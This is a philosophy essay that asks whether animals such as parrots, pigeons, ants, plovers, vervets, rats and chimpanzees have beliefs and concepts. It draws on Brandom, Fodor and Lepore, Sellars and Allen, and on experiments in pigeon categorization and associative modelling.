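Another of Brandom's cases answers a possible objection in the parrot's defence, that the wand's owner sees only a light while the parrot sees the colour itself. Brandom supposes that a trainer could condition him to put Toltec potsherds in one pile, saying "ping", and Aztec ones in another, saying "pong". He would see every sherd clearly and make no errors, but would not know that he was sorting them by who had made them.

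Both examples work partly because the sorter can miss an obvious further fact. With red, such a fact is less obvious, since one might think there is little to know about red beyond how it looks. Sellars would reply that seeing a colour cannot be evidence for anything until the perceiver has applied a concept to it. Philosophers who think experience can justify beliefs by itself will not accept this. They can still agree that the parrot lacks a belief, because how a thing looks to someone can differ from what they take to be true of it, as in the illusion.

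### Fodor's objection

Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, argue that Brandom is wrong about what the observer has that the parrot lacks. On the view they favour, having the concept of red means being able to think about redness as such. The ability to draw inferences about red things results from having the concept, and isn't what having it consists in. Brandom says that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does because she has mastered more of the inferences. Fodor and Lepore reply that she just knows more about tellurium.

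Fodor and Lepore also ask which inferences make a concept what it is. The traditional answer is those that hold purely because of what the words mean, such as the inference from "It's a cat" to "It's an animal". Brandom cannot give this answer without circularity, because he wants to explain meaning in terms of inference. He also includes inferences like the one from lightning to thunder, which is good because of facts about the weather rather than the rules of English. If a concept includes every inference that is good because of facts about the world, nobody has mastered more than a fraction of those inferences. Fodor and Lepore conclude that in the limit "only God has any concepts".

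Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, offers two replies, one of which he takes from Sellars. It counts the inferences that would still hold if things were different. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083 degrees, so that inference is part of the concept of copper. Even if all the coins in my pocket happen to be copper, the inference from "It's in my pocket" to "It's copper" is not part of the concept, because a nickel would not become copper if I put it there. Brandom accepts the odd consequence that people who are wrong about the laws of nature are using the wrong concepts as well as getting the facts wrong.

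The other reply, which Brandom adopts, is to count all the inferences. Two people then hardly ever mean exactly the same thing by a word. Brandom says they can communicate anyway, as long as each can work out what follows from a remark given the other's beliefs as well as their own. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus, and in that sense he meant something different by "electron" from what Brandom means, but the two can still be talking about the same particles.

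Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, find neither reply convincing. If a train was due at six, it would have arrived by now had it been on time, but nobody thinks the timetable is part of the concept of a train. Whoever discovered the specific gravity of water learned something about water and did not replace the concept. These are good objections to the claim that a concept's content consists in its role in inference.

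The argument about the parrot relies on a much weaker premise than that claim, namely that a believer must be able to draw some inferences, whichever they are. The original parrot draws none. Which inferences count matters for intermediate cases, such as the bird with 66 trained answers.

Fodor and Lepore need not grant even the weaker premise. They can agree that "red" would mean something else if nothing red were coloured, and still deny that a thinker must be able to infer "coloured" from "red". They think there could be minds that can think of things but not think that anything is so. On their view, such a mind might have the concept of red. But it would have no beliefs about what is red, because to believe is to think that something is so.

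Their own theory does not support identifying concepts with sorting abilities either. A person who can recognise typical pets and typical fish may be unable to recognise a typical pet fish, because good conditions for recognising pets may be bad for recognising fish. Yet anyone who has the concepts of a pet and of a fish can think of a pet fish. Concepts combine in a way that recognitional skills do not, so having a concept cannot be the same as having such a skill. Fodor and Lepore say that inferential roles also fail to combine in the right way, but McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, argues that a theory built on Brandom's ideas can account for their examples.

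### How much inference is enough, and whether it is only more training

Brandom points out that if a two-year-old says, "The house is on fire," we wouldn't usually take him to believe it, because he doesn't yet know what would follow from it or what would count as evidence for it. If a five-year-old says the same thing, we ask her how she knows and what she thinks we should do. Brandom doesn't think a precise amount of inferential skill separates the two children. He compares the question to the age at which a signature on a mortgage becomes binding. Some 17-year-olds understand mortgages better than some 22-year-olds, but a community has to decide when to start holding people responsible, and it doesn't get any fact wrong by picking an age.

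This is plausible for claims made in public but less so for beliefs. Suppose the five-year-old's family never takes anything she says seriously. She smells smoke, shuts the kitchen door, wakes her brother and takes him outside. Surely she believes the house is on fire, whether or not anybody holds her to it. Brandom requires both practical skill in reasoning and recognition of that skill by others, but here the skill alone seems to be enough.

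Brandom's account of how children acquire the skill appears to undermine his argument. They first learn to say "green" when they see green things, as a parrot could. Then they learn that it is all right to go from "green" to "coloured" but not from "green" to "red". He describes this second stage as learning further reliable responses, this time to utterances. If one trained response does not amount to understanding, it is fair to ask why many of them together should.

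Sellars saw a regress in the view that inference is more than a trained response because the person who infers follows a rule they understand. A child would need a language in which to understand the rules of its first language. *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity* (Akagi, 2009) explains how he avoids the regress. Some rules are about what people ought to do, such as keep promises, and only someone who understands such a rule can obey it. Others are about how things ought to be. For example, clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour, and a clock can meet or fall short of that standard without understanding anything. Sellars thought much of our use of language is governed by rules of this second kind, and that it fits them because other people encouraged the responses that fitted and discouraged the rest.

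This stops the regress, but as Fodor and Lepore point out, behaviour that accords with one rule also accords with every equivalent rule, so training alone does not show which rule the child has grasped. Fodor and Lepore also doubt that anyone has explained how training could produce understanding in a creature that starts with no thoughts.

Training explains why the parrot's squawk fits a rule, just as it does for the child's responses, so training cannot be what distinguishes them. Sellars describes three kinds of transition that a speaker learns to make: from the world to a sentence, from one sentence to another, and from a sentence to an action. The child learns all three, while the parrot in Brandom's example has only the first. Trained responses can together amount to applying a concept even if none of them does so alone. This answers the worry about training, but it brings Brandom closer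 to Schwitzgebel than the talk of commitments suggests. Both hold that a single response is not enough and that a rich enough pattern is, though Brandom insists that the pattern must include reasoning.

### Infants, animals and two different conclusions

Many people will think an argument must be wrong if it denies beliefs to dogs and babies. Brandom replies that anyone may call a mere label a kind of concept, "so as not to be beastly to the beasts", as long as they do not assume that a creature with labels has everything that comes with being able to describe things. This is a reasonable rule for using the word "concept", but it does not settle whether a dog waiting by its bowl believes that dinner is coming.

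Brandom's parrot example supports only one of the two conclusions he accepts. It shows that sorting is not the same as applying a concept. His other conclusion, that only speakers have concepts, is much stronger. *Articulating Reasons* takes it as a starting point and does not try to establish it in the introduction. To reach it from the parrot example, we would need the further premise that one classification can be a reason for another only among creatures that ask each other for reasons. The example cannot support that premise, because the parrot makes no inferences, spoken or unspoken. Donald Davidson gave separate arguments for tying belief to language.

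Some of Brandom's examples make the stronger conclusion look doubtful. He imagines clearing an attic full of boxes with coloured stickers on them. The stickers are mere labels until he learns that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means sort again later. They then describe the boxes, because something follows from each colour. The consequence is an action, and an animal could presumably learn that sort of consequence without words. Brandom says that creatures which can describe are rational in the minimal sense that they can treat one classification as a reason for or against another. He leaves open whether chimpanzees or grey parrots can also use conditionals, which is harder.

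Sellars himself came to credit animals with considerable mental abilities. According to Koons and Sachs (2022), in *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, he thought that animals find their way about using inner states that work like maps, an idea he drew partly from the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. Animals also make what he called Humean inferences, after the philosopher David Hume, such as going from seeing lightning to expecting thunder. If no thunder comes, the expectation may weaken, but nobody can argue the animal out of it. Sellars contrasted such creatures with those whose representations include logical operators, something like our "not" and "all", a distinction that slides by O'Shea trace to his late paper "Mental Events".

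A hungry fox that finds the barn door shut and digs under the wall appears to combine information about where the hens are, what it wants and which way in is closed. The fox may well be applying a concept if that only requires using one classification together with others to reach a conclusion. But if applying a concept also requires being answerable to others' demands for reasons, neither the fox nor the parrot does so.

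## What pigeons do when they sort pictures

Psychologists have been training pigeons to sort pictures since the 1960s. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking a key when a photograph contained people. The birds learned quickly and then sorted photographs they had never seen. Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that the task was easy because the birds already had the concept of a person and only needed to apply it to photographs. Dittrich, Adam and colleagues (2010) are more cautious, because it isn't obvious that a pigeon sees in a photograph what we see. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived some 310 million years ago, and their visual systems have evolved separately since.

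### Trees, water and one woman

Herrnstein and colleagues later tried other categories on 11 pigeons. Four birds had to respond to pictures containing any part of a tree, three to pictures containing water, and four to pictures of one particular woman, photographed from time to time over about a year. Half the pictures in each experiment were positive, meaning they contained the target. In a daily session, a bird saw 80 slides for about half a minute each. Pecks at a positive slide occasionally produced food. Pecks at a negative slide produced no food and could delay the next slide. After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten with only new pictures.

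Pigeons don't give yes-or-no answers in this set-up. They peck faster at some slides than at others. Herrnstein and colleagues therefore ranked the slides in each session by pecking rate, ignoring any pecks at a positive slide after food had arrived, and calculated an index of discrimination:

p = U / (n₊ × n₋).

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative slides, and U is the number of positive-negative pairs in which the bird pecked faster at the positive slide. A bird that pecked at random would score about 0.5, and a perfect sorter would score 1. With 40 slides of each kind, an index of .853 means that the bird pecked faster at the positive slide in about 1,365 of the 1,600 possible pairs. It does not mean that the bird got 85 per cent of the pictures right.

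The table gives the average for each category, based on each bird's median score over the ten sessions.

| Category | Birds | Pictures | Average index | A negative picture that most birds got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4 | 1,840 | .853 | A stalk of celery |
| Water | 3 | 1,760 | .790 | Bananas in cellophane bags |
| One woman | 4 | 1,600 | .790 | Her husband wearing her scarf |

The birds did as well on these new pictures as in training sessions that mixed old pictures with new ones. The celery matters because it is green and leafy, so a bird that pecked at anything with a leafy texture would have pecked at it. Many other contents are still possible, as the disjunction problem would lead us to expect. Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any visual feature shared by all the trees and nothing else.

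Most of the pictures that nearly all the birds got wrong were also hard for people, such as one in which the trees were barely visible. But at least three of the four birds in the third experiment also misclassified a picture of the woman's child, who sometimes appeared beside her in the positive slides. Perhaps those birds had learned something about who appeared with the woman as well as about the woman herself.

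A stray cue, such as a click from the projector, could have revealed which slides were positive. To check, the experimenters picked one set of new pictures that they thought were easy and another that they thought were hard. Nine of the 11 birds sorted the hard set barely better than chance. A click would have worked just as well for hard pictures, so those birds must have been using what was in the photographs. Only four birds did better than usual on the easy set.

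The birds had not learned these categories from everyday experience either. They lived on the seventh floor, with trees visible about 200 yards away, had seen little water outside their drinking cups, and had never met the woman. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that pigeons have an innate tendency to group varied examples roughly as we do, though obviously not an innate category for one particular woman.

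Later experimenters found that pigeons could sort much less natural things. *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso* (Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita, 1995) reports that pigeons trained to tell the two painters apart could then sort paintings by them that the birds had not seen before. The pigeons also extended the distinction to other artists, such as Cézanne and Braque. Few people would conclude that a pigeon has the concept of cubism. Honeybees can learn to tell Monet from Picasso too, and *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* attributes this to a general capacity to extract visual characteristics from complex images. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) similarly think that pigeons probably reduce a category of pictures to a few visual features.

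### Stripes instead of photographs

Experimenters struggle to find out how a bird sorts photographs when nobody can list what the photographs have in common. Many therefore use round patches of black and white stripes that differ only in the stripes' width and tilt. Suppose we score each patch from 0 to 100 for width and for tilt. In a rule-based task, only one score matters. For example, patches with a width score above 50 go in category A and the rest in category B. In an information-integration task, the category depends on both scores together. For example, a patch might belong to A whenever its width score is higher than its tilt score.

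People usually learn rule-based tasks faster than information-integration tasks. A popular explanation is that people have two ways of learning categories. They can form and test a rule that they can put into words, such as "wide stripes go in A", or they can slowly build up associations from feedback. A rule in words works well when only width matters, but it is hard to say in words how a certain width compares with a certain tilt. On this explanation, people start an information-integration task by trying simple rules and have to give them up before they can master it.

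Pigeons learn rule-based and information-integration tasks at about the same speed. *Categorization* describes an experiment in which eight pigeons learned each kind of task and neither group had any advantage. In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) report that pigeons needed an average of 4.25 sessions to reach 85 per cent accuracy on a rule-based task and 4.50 on an information-integration task. With only four birds in each group, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. But a bird that formed rules should have found the rule-based task much easier, as people do.

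Turner and Wasserman also analysed what happened when the experimenters changed the categories. Some patches kept their old category, some switched to the opposite one, and some came from a range of widths and tilts the birds had not seen before. A person who worked out the new rule would improve on all three groups at once. The pigeons started with high accuracy on the first group, well below chance on the second and around chance on the third, and then relearned each group gradually. They did this in the rule-based task as well as in the other one.

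In O'Donoghue and Wasserman's (2025) *A Comparative Investigation of Task Switching Performance in Category Learning Paradigms*, pigeons learned the rule-based tasks more slowly than the other kind, because sorting by tilt alone took them 18.5 sessions on average. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pigeons used rules, and it probably means that they notice tilt less readily than width. O'Donoghue and Wasserman also doubt that the two kinds of task reliably lead people to learn in different ways. Their human participants seemed to use rules in both.

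### A model with two adjustable numbers

Turner and Wasserman wanted to know how simple a learner could be and still behave like their pigeons. They wrote a computer model that only associates regions of the space of widths and tilts with responses. It is a small network with three layers. The first takes in the width and tilt of a patch, the second is a hidden layer made up of a grid of 400 points spread over the space, and the third chooses A or B. Each point in the grid has two association strengths, one for A and one for B.

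When a patch s appears, it activates every point on the grid, but nearby points more than distant ones. The activation of point xᵢ is

K(xᵢ, s) = exp(−δ × distance between xᵢ and s),

where the distance is the difference in width plus the difference in tilt. The model multiplies each point's activation by its association strength for A and adds up the results, which gives the evidence for A. It does the same for B. The probability of choosing A is then the evidence for A divided by the total evidence for both.

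After each choice, the model learns which category was correct and corrects its associations:

new strength = old strength + α × (f − old strength) × K(xᵢ, s).

The value of f is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other. Suppose α is 0.1 and a point exactly matches a patch from category A. If the point's strength for A starts at 0, it rises to 0.1 after one trial and to 0.19 after a second with the same patch. The strength of a point further away, with an activation of 0.5, rises to only 0.05 after the first trial. Learning slows as the prediction improves, because the correction depends on the remaining error.

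The model has only two free parameters, which Turner and Wasserman adjusted to fit each bird. One is the learning rate, α. The other, δ, determines how far learning spreads to similar patches. The model closely matched the learning curves of 24 pigeons across four tasks, including the gradual relearning after the categories changed.

### Rings

In one task, category A formed a ring when plotted by width and tilt, and category B formed a larger ring around it. No single cut-off on width or tilt separates the rings. A person trying to state a rule would need something like "medium widths go in A, but only if the tilt is also medium". A pigeon learning by association needs no such rule, because it can learn a separate response to each region.

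Wasserman et al. (2024) report in *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning* that the eight pigeons in this task reached more than 85 per cent accuracy on both categories. Turner and Wasserman report that when they then saw patches from outside the training rings, the birds did even better on those from the centre of the inner ring and from beyond the outer ring than on the kinds they had trained with. The birds were right only about 60 per cent of the time on patches from the gap between the rings.

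The model explains why the birds did best on patches they had never seen, an effect psychologists call peak shift. During training, some of what the birds learn about one ring spreads to the other and weakens the correct response there. Patches in the centre are further from the outer ring than the inner ring is, so they receive less of this interference. Likewise, patches beyond the outer ring receive less interference from the inner one.

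A harder task cut each ring into four sections and assigned them to A and B in a way that left almost no usable rule. Four pigeons averaged 68 per cent, with 73 per cent in the middle of the sections and 63 per cent near the boundaries. The average is modest, but the model predicts the drop near the boundaries.

### Four background colours

In *Pigeons exhibit flexibility but not rule formation in dimensional learning, stimulus generalization, and task switching*, O'Donoghue, Broschard and Wasserman (2020) taught pigeons four sorting schemes at once. One scheme divided the patches by width, one by tilt, and two along the diagonals. The schemes came up in random order, and only the background colour showed which one applied, so the same patch could belong to category A against one colour and to category B against another. This was more demanding than the task set by Herrnstein and colleagues,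 who never asked one bird to sort the same picture in two ways. Turner and Wasserman later modelled the results.

Four pigeons each learned to sort patches differently depending on the background, and they learned the rule-based and information-integration schemes at similar speeds. This may seem to take more than association, since each bird appears to consult the background and then decide how to treat the patch.

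Turner and Wasserman gave the model a separate table of associations for each background colour, whereas the birds had to discover by trial and error that the background mattered. The researchers acknowledge that this feature of the task does not explicitly test for associative learning. The model's success here is therefore weaker evidence than its success with the rings.

The gap is fairly easy to fill, though. Four tables of 400 points amount to one table of 1,600 points in which colour is a third property, alongside width and tilt. A learner that can distinguish a patch on red from the same patch on blue can associate each combination with its own response, using the same correction rule. It only has to keep what it learns about one colour from spreading to the others. Nothing in this learner represents a scheme, or a decision to change schemes. Context-sensitive sorting can therefore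 be learned by association, even though Turner and Wasserman's model had part of the solution built in.

The speed of the birds' responses fits this explanation. People who alternate between two ways of sorting tend to slow down when they switch, as if they had to replace one set of instructions with another. In O'Donoghue and Wasserman's experiment, people took about 1.3 seconds to respond after a switch and 1.0 seconds otherwise. Pigeons switching between two schemes on a colour cue were right about 89 per cent of the time and did not slow down after a switch. If red-plus-patch and blue-plus-patch are simply different pictures to the bird, it has no instructions to replace and so no reason to slow down.

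O'Donoghue and Wasserman tested that idea by removing the colour just before the patch appeared, so that the birds could not see the two together. Accuracy fell to about 78 per cent in the rule-based group and 83 per cent in the other, but switching still did not hurt the birds' performance. They must have briefly kept some trace of the colour, which requires a little memory as well as association. But a trace that only selects between two pecks is still very different from a state that can serve many purposes.

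Some researchers who have seen pigeons switch tasks describe it less modestly, and Wasserman himself has described it in different ways. In *Executive control and task switching in pigeons*, Castro and Wasserman concluded that bird brains can support behaviour characteristic of executive functioning, the kind of control people use to direct attention and change plans. The University of Iowa's *Cognitive flexibility* describes a later experiment in which pigeons learned to shift their attention between two sets of features depending on the context. Turner and Wasserman's model has no mechanism for attention, so it would have to be extended to explain that result, but attention to the right features would not by itself be belief.

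### How far the model reaches

Turner and Wasserman acknowledge that they tried only one kind of associative model and did not test whether adding other mechanisms would improve it. They doubt that more sophisticated mechanisms would show up in these four tasks, but accept that pigeons might use more sophisticated strategies under other conditions. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* leaves the same possibility open after a different experiment, in which neither rats nor pigeons seemed to extract a rule. The rule was hard, and only about half of the human adults who master such problems show signs of using it.

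The model also starts from two numbers for each patch, so it leaves out the visual processing that would produce them. Nobody can describe a photograph of an oak in this way. For photographs, Wasserman et al. use a different model, which treats each picture as a collection of elements. Some elements occur in only one picture, while others are shared by pictures in the same category, and learning from errors determines how much influence each has. Herrnstein and colleagues had rejected theories based on common elements because they found nothing that all the trees shared. But a learner that adds up many weak associations doesn't need a feature common to all trees, as long as enough trees share some elements with enough others. The common-elements model also helps explain why pigeons learn much more slowly when experimenters group photographs arbitrarily.

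### Whether association rules out belief

If the model is right about the pigeons in all four tasks, one could conclude that they have no beliefs about what they sort. Turner and Wasserman argue that if two mechanisms can reproduce the birds' behaviour, this is evidence that the birds use only those two. Each association in the model leads only to a choice between A and B. A pigeon that learned this way would have only coupled states, and so would lack what most representationalists mean by belief. Brandom would add that nothing in the model serves as a reason for anything.

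The other conclusion is that the model only removes the need to mention belief when explaining these results. It shows that association is enough for the tasks, but the bird may have other abilities that the tasks did not require. A person pressing a button whenever a light turns green could be just as easy to model, and the model would leave out nearly everything the person believes.

O'Donoghue and Wasserman give a good reason for caution about the first conclusion, although they are not writing about belief. They fitted a standard set of models to their pigeons' choices and found that most birds in the rule-based group matched a model that researchers often take as a sign of rule use in people. They did not conclude that the pigeons used rules, because different processes can produce the same pattern of choices, and they recommend the same caution with people. It seems fair to apply it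 to associative models too.

Explaining the sorting as "only association" may not rule out belief, because association is a way of acquiring a state, whereas belief, on most accounts, depends on what the state does once acquired. Someone who gets ill after eating oysters a few times may come to believe by association that oysters make them ill. On Dretske's account, this sort of training is what gives an inner state the function of carrying information. For Schwitzgebel, the mechanism doesn't matter if the dispositions are rich enough. Turner and Wasserman note that machine learning also relies on associative algorithms, so anyone who thinks that learning from errors excludes belief would have to deny beliefs to language models before looking at anything they do.

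The second conclusion is more convincing. Turner and Wasserman call the comparison with a machine a heuristic and set aside philosophical questions about animal minds, but their model still challenges the constitutive claim. The model sorts new patches reliably, so a defender of that claim has to say that 800 association strengths and a correction rule believe that a patch belongs to category A. Some defenders would accept this, as Dennett accepted that a thermostat has beliefs.

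### How much the sorting is worth as evidence

The model matters even more for the evidential claim, because it changes how surprising the sorting would be in a bird without beliefs. Consider two hypotheses about a pigeon that sorts pictures of trees. According to the first, it believes that there is a tree in the picture. According to the second, it has associations between pictures and pecks and nothing more. Bayes' theorem takes a simple form when we compare two hypotheses:

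new odds = old odds × P(sorting | belief) / P(sorting | association alone).

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose we start with even odds that a bird has the belief rather than associations alone, and that a bird with the belief would be 95 per cent likely to sort reliably. Before anyone had built a good associative model, it might have seemed reasonable to give a bird with associations alone only a 20 per cent chance of sorting reliably. Reliable sorting would then have raised the probability of belief from 50 to about 83 per cent. If we conclude from the model that the true figure is 90 per cent, the odds become 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, and the same sorting raises the probability of belief only to about 51 per cent.

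The 90 per cent figure has to come from something we know works by association alone, such as the model. We could not get it by counting successful pigeons, because whether pigeons have beliefs is the question. For photographs the figure should perhaps be lower, since the evidence that association is enough comes from a different model. If it were 60 per cent, the sorting would raise the probability of belief to about 61 per cent.

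Testing more sorting would not help much. Suppose instead that the bird takes a different kind of test, such as whether it can use the same information for another purpose, and that it would pass with a probability of 80 per cent if it had the belief and 10 per cent if it had only associations. A pass would multiply the odds of belief by eight, raising the probability from 51 to about 89 per cent. A failure would lower it from 51 to about 19 per cent. This assumes that, whether the bird has the belief or only associations, success at sorting makes a pass no more or less likely.

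Sorting alone would have the same effect only if the bird succeeded in 39 more experiments with likelihoods of 95 and 90 per cent, and if each experiment counted as independent evidence. The experiments would not really be independent, because a bird whose associations can handle trees and water can probably handle cars and chairs too.

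## What animals must do beyond sorting to count as believers

The weakest condition philosophers have proposed for counting an animal as a believer is that it uses the same information for more than one purpose. The pigeons' sorting tasks did not require this. Some philosophers also require the animal to notice its own mistakes, or to change its mind when the evidence changes, and Donald Davidson thought it would have to speak.

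### The ant and the plover

When a *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* worker ant has been dead for a day or more, the first nestmate to find the body feels it with its antennae and carries it to the refuse pile. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, quote the entomologist E. O. Wilson's description of what triggers this behaviour. The ants do the same with paper treated with an extract of dead ants, and with almost anything that smells of oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. They even carry away live nestmates that an experimenter has daubed with it.

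If we know that an ant has smelled oleic acid, we can predict fairly exactly what it will do next. We can't predict what someone will do just from knowing what they believe, because it also depends on what they want or fear. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, give the example of Harry, who believes that the sun is shining. He goes to the beach if he wants a tan, and stays at home if he is worried about skin cancer. Starzak and Newen follow the philosopher Kim Sterelny in treating beliefs as decoupled states. The ant's state is coupled, because it registers a corpse and starts the removal in one step. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls such states *pushmi-pullyu representations*, because they combine a description of the world with an instruction.

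Unlike the ant, the piping plover can learn, but that isn't enough to make it a believer. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, this small shorebird pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away, and then flies off. Plovers treat people as predators, but they can learn that a particular person who has often walked past the nest without attacking it is harmless. Learning changes what sets off the display, but however much a plover learns, it does only one thing in this situation with the information that something is a predator. A pigeon that learns several sorting schemes, but uses all of them to choose between two pecks, is much the same.

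Starzak and Newen therefore recommend looking at how an animal's behaviour develops over time, to find out whether the animal can use what it learns in new kinds of behaviour or only to adjust the trigger of an old one. A single action can't show this, however clever it looks.

Rats do better than plovers. In an eight-arm maze, a rat can learn that if it finds ordinary food in the second arm in the morning, it will find chocolate in the seventh arm at midday. Starzak and Newen argue that this is more than a habit of running down the seventh arm, because the rat has separate pieces of information about the food, the place and the time of day, and can recombine them when the arrangement changes. Rats can also learn to treat one maze as two independent sets of three arms, plus two arms that don't matter. Some rats do navigate by rigid routines, and their behaviour may be just habit.

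Unlike Brandom's imaginary parrot, which has a single squawk, Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could classify an object by five colours, four shapes and three materials. These twelve categories give 60 combinations, so a bird that can apply them separately to one object can represent it in a way that Brandom's parrot can't. This shows that the information has parts that can be recombined, but we would need separate tests to find out how many things the parrot can do with it.

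### Belief as a matter of degree

Most animals fall somewhere between the plover and Harry. Vervet monkeys run up trees when a leopard comes, look up and hide in bushes when an eagle comes, and stand up and search the grass when there is a snake. Their information about predators is closely tied to these responses, but they can use what they know about social relations in their group for many different actions. The same monkey can therefore have states that are very belief-like about social relations and much less so about predators.

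Decoupling can vary in how many kinds of action a state guides and in how many of the animal's other states it combines with. Honeybees have to learn the sun's course over the landscape, and they remember the direction of a food source for many minutes before they dance to tell other bees about it. They combine several pieces of information, but can use them for far fewer purposes than a rat can. Starzak and Newen are willing to speak of belief even in honeybees, as long as we understand belief as coming in degrees.

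Peter Carruthers, a philosopher with a similar view of belief, thinks beliefs must be fully decoupled from motivation. He explains the differences between species partly by how much they can hold in mind at once. Starzak and Newen find it more plausible that decoupling evolved gradually. They also point out that human beliefs are never completely free of tendencies to act, so full decoupling is a poor standard for other animals.

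This may make belief too easy to attribute, since almost every animal shows some flexibility. If frogs have beliefs, that should be a significant discovery, not the result of redefining a word. Starzak and Newen agree, and propose to treat flexibility as a measure of how belief-like a state is instead of a test that an animal passes or fails. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the rat believes there is chocolate in the seventh arm. We learn only that the rat is closer to believing this than the plover is to believing that a fox is dangerous. Sorting also looks like weaker evidence of belief on this view, since a completely coupled state is enough to produce it.

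### Noticing a mistake

An animal might use information in many ways without ever finding out that it is wrong. Allen and Hauser think the ability to find this out is an important part of having a concept. They distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. Suppose we teach someone who knows nothing about cars to pick out distributors, the parts that send current to the spark plugs, by their shape. That person can recognise distributors but doesn't know what they are. Someone who knows what a distributor does can also recognise one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a dummy that only looks right.

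Ants recognise dead nestmates in the sense that they detect oleic acid, and in a normal nest the things that smell of it are the dead ones. But they don't recognise them as dead. People can change what they count as a sign of death. For example, since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, they have treated a missing pulse as evidence of death but not as proof. A person who has mistaken a drugged man for a corpse will also be more careful next time. Allen and Hauser argue that people can make these changes only because they represent death separately from the signs by which they detect it.

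Colin Allen later turned this idea into a criterion. Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, argues that we can reasonably attribute a concept of X to an animal when three things are true:

1. It systematically tells some Xs from some things that aren't Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so.
3. It gets better at telling them apart because it can detect those mistakes.

The argument for a separate representation depends on the second condition. The bird discussed earlier pecks at leafy wallpaper as well as at trees. If its state is only a response to leafy textures, then responding to the wallpaper is correct, and the bird has no mistake to notice. To treat the peck as a mistake, the bird must compare it with something other than how the picture looks at that moment. Allen calls this an internal standard of comparison. It would also help with the disjunction problem,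 because a bird that treated its own response to wallpaper as an error would give us a reason to think its state was about trees, and that reason would come from the bird instead of the experimenter.

Allen's criterion depends heavily on what counts as detecting a mistake. The simple model of pigeon learning also improves by correcting errors, and it would be odd if that were enough for having a concept. But the model receives the right answer from outside, as a pigeon does when it gets no grain. The criterion is much more plausible if the animal has to discover the mistake itself, for instance by landing on something it took for a branch and then treating similar-looking things with more caution.

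Allen and Hauser described two thought experiments that could show this kind of ability. In the first, a few days after a young vervet died, researchers would play its mother a recording of its distress call. If she looked towards the loudspeaker as usual, this would tell us little. If she began to search, she might think the infant was nearby, or she might be startled to hear a dead infant call. Allen and Hauser think ignoring the call would be the most telling response, since a mother who thought her infant was only missing ought to look for it. But they admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret, because she might not have heard the call.

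The second experiment would work with many species. Researchers would give one animal a drug that makes it look dead, let the others react, and let it wake up. They would then drug the same animal again, and later a different one. Animals that responded differently both times from how they first reacted would have changed what they take as a sign of death, whereas animals that reacted as before would seem not to distinguish death from its signs. Allen and Hauser also raise the obvious ethical objections to both experiments.

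### A test for concepts, or a proposal about them

Allen presents his criterion as an empirical one and compares it with evidence of murder. Blood on someone's socks can be a good reason to suspect them, although it isn't part of what it means to be a murderer. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, thinks this comparison fails. We already know what murder is and have other ways to find out whether someone committed it, so we can check how well bloody socks indicate it. Nobody has a separate way to find out whether an animal has a concept. Observation can show that a monkey meets each of Allen's three conditions, but it can't show that an animal that meets them has a concept, because that claim is a proposal about how to use the word "concept".

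This is a good objection to calling the criterion a test, but it doesn't make it arbitrary. Parellada thinks the criterion describes some animals better than Davidson's stricter view does. His example is again the vervets, which give a different alarm call for each of three kinds of predator. Young vervets sometimes call at the wrong animal and improve as they grow up. Adults gradually stop paying attention to an individual that keeps raising false alarms. Parellada concludes that vervets detect and correct their errors.

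If he is right, the vervets' classification of predators passes Allen's test, even though Starzak and Newen consider it closely coupled to a few responses. Decoupling concerns what an animal can do with a state, while error detection concerns how the animal enters and leaves it. But the evidence that vervets detect their errors is not very strong. The plover also learns which intruders are harmless, and a young monkey could improve in the same way without registering that an earlier call had been wrong.

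Apes provide better evidence. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes an experiment with two boxes with windows and lenses that made the food inside look larger or smaller. The ape chose a box, and the experimenter then turned both boxes to show the food through different lenses. When the new view conflicted with the first choice, apes and five-year-old children peeked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. According to *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, those that peeked looked first where their earlier belief suggested the better food was. An animal that only followed the newest information would have had no reason to check the old choice.

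Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees took the certain reward more often when they hadn't been able to see which cup the food went into, and when there were more places where unseen food could be. They seem to have been sensitive to the chance of being wrong before finding out whether they were. But this could be a feeling of uncertainty without the thought that a guess might be false.

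### Chimpanzees and conflicting clues

Believing something usually involves holding on to it against weak evidence and giving it up when better evidence appears. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) report five experiments testing whether chimpanzees do this, run at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. Between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each experiment and had to work out which box contained food.

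Fifteen chimpanzees took part in the first two experiments. A chimpanzee got a clue about one box and chose, then got a clue about the other box and chose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the procedure. In the first experiment, the weak clue was the sound of something rattling in a box, and the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food behind a box, and the strong clue was a rattle. On some other trials, the chimpanzee got only one clue and one choice. It could therefore never be sure of a second choice and had to take the first one seriously.

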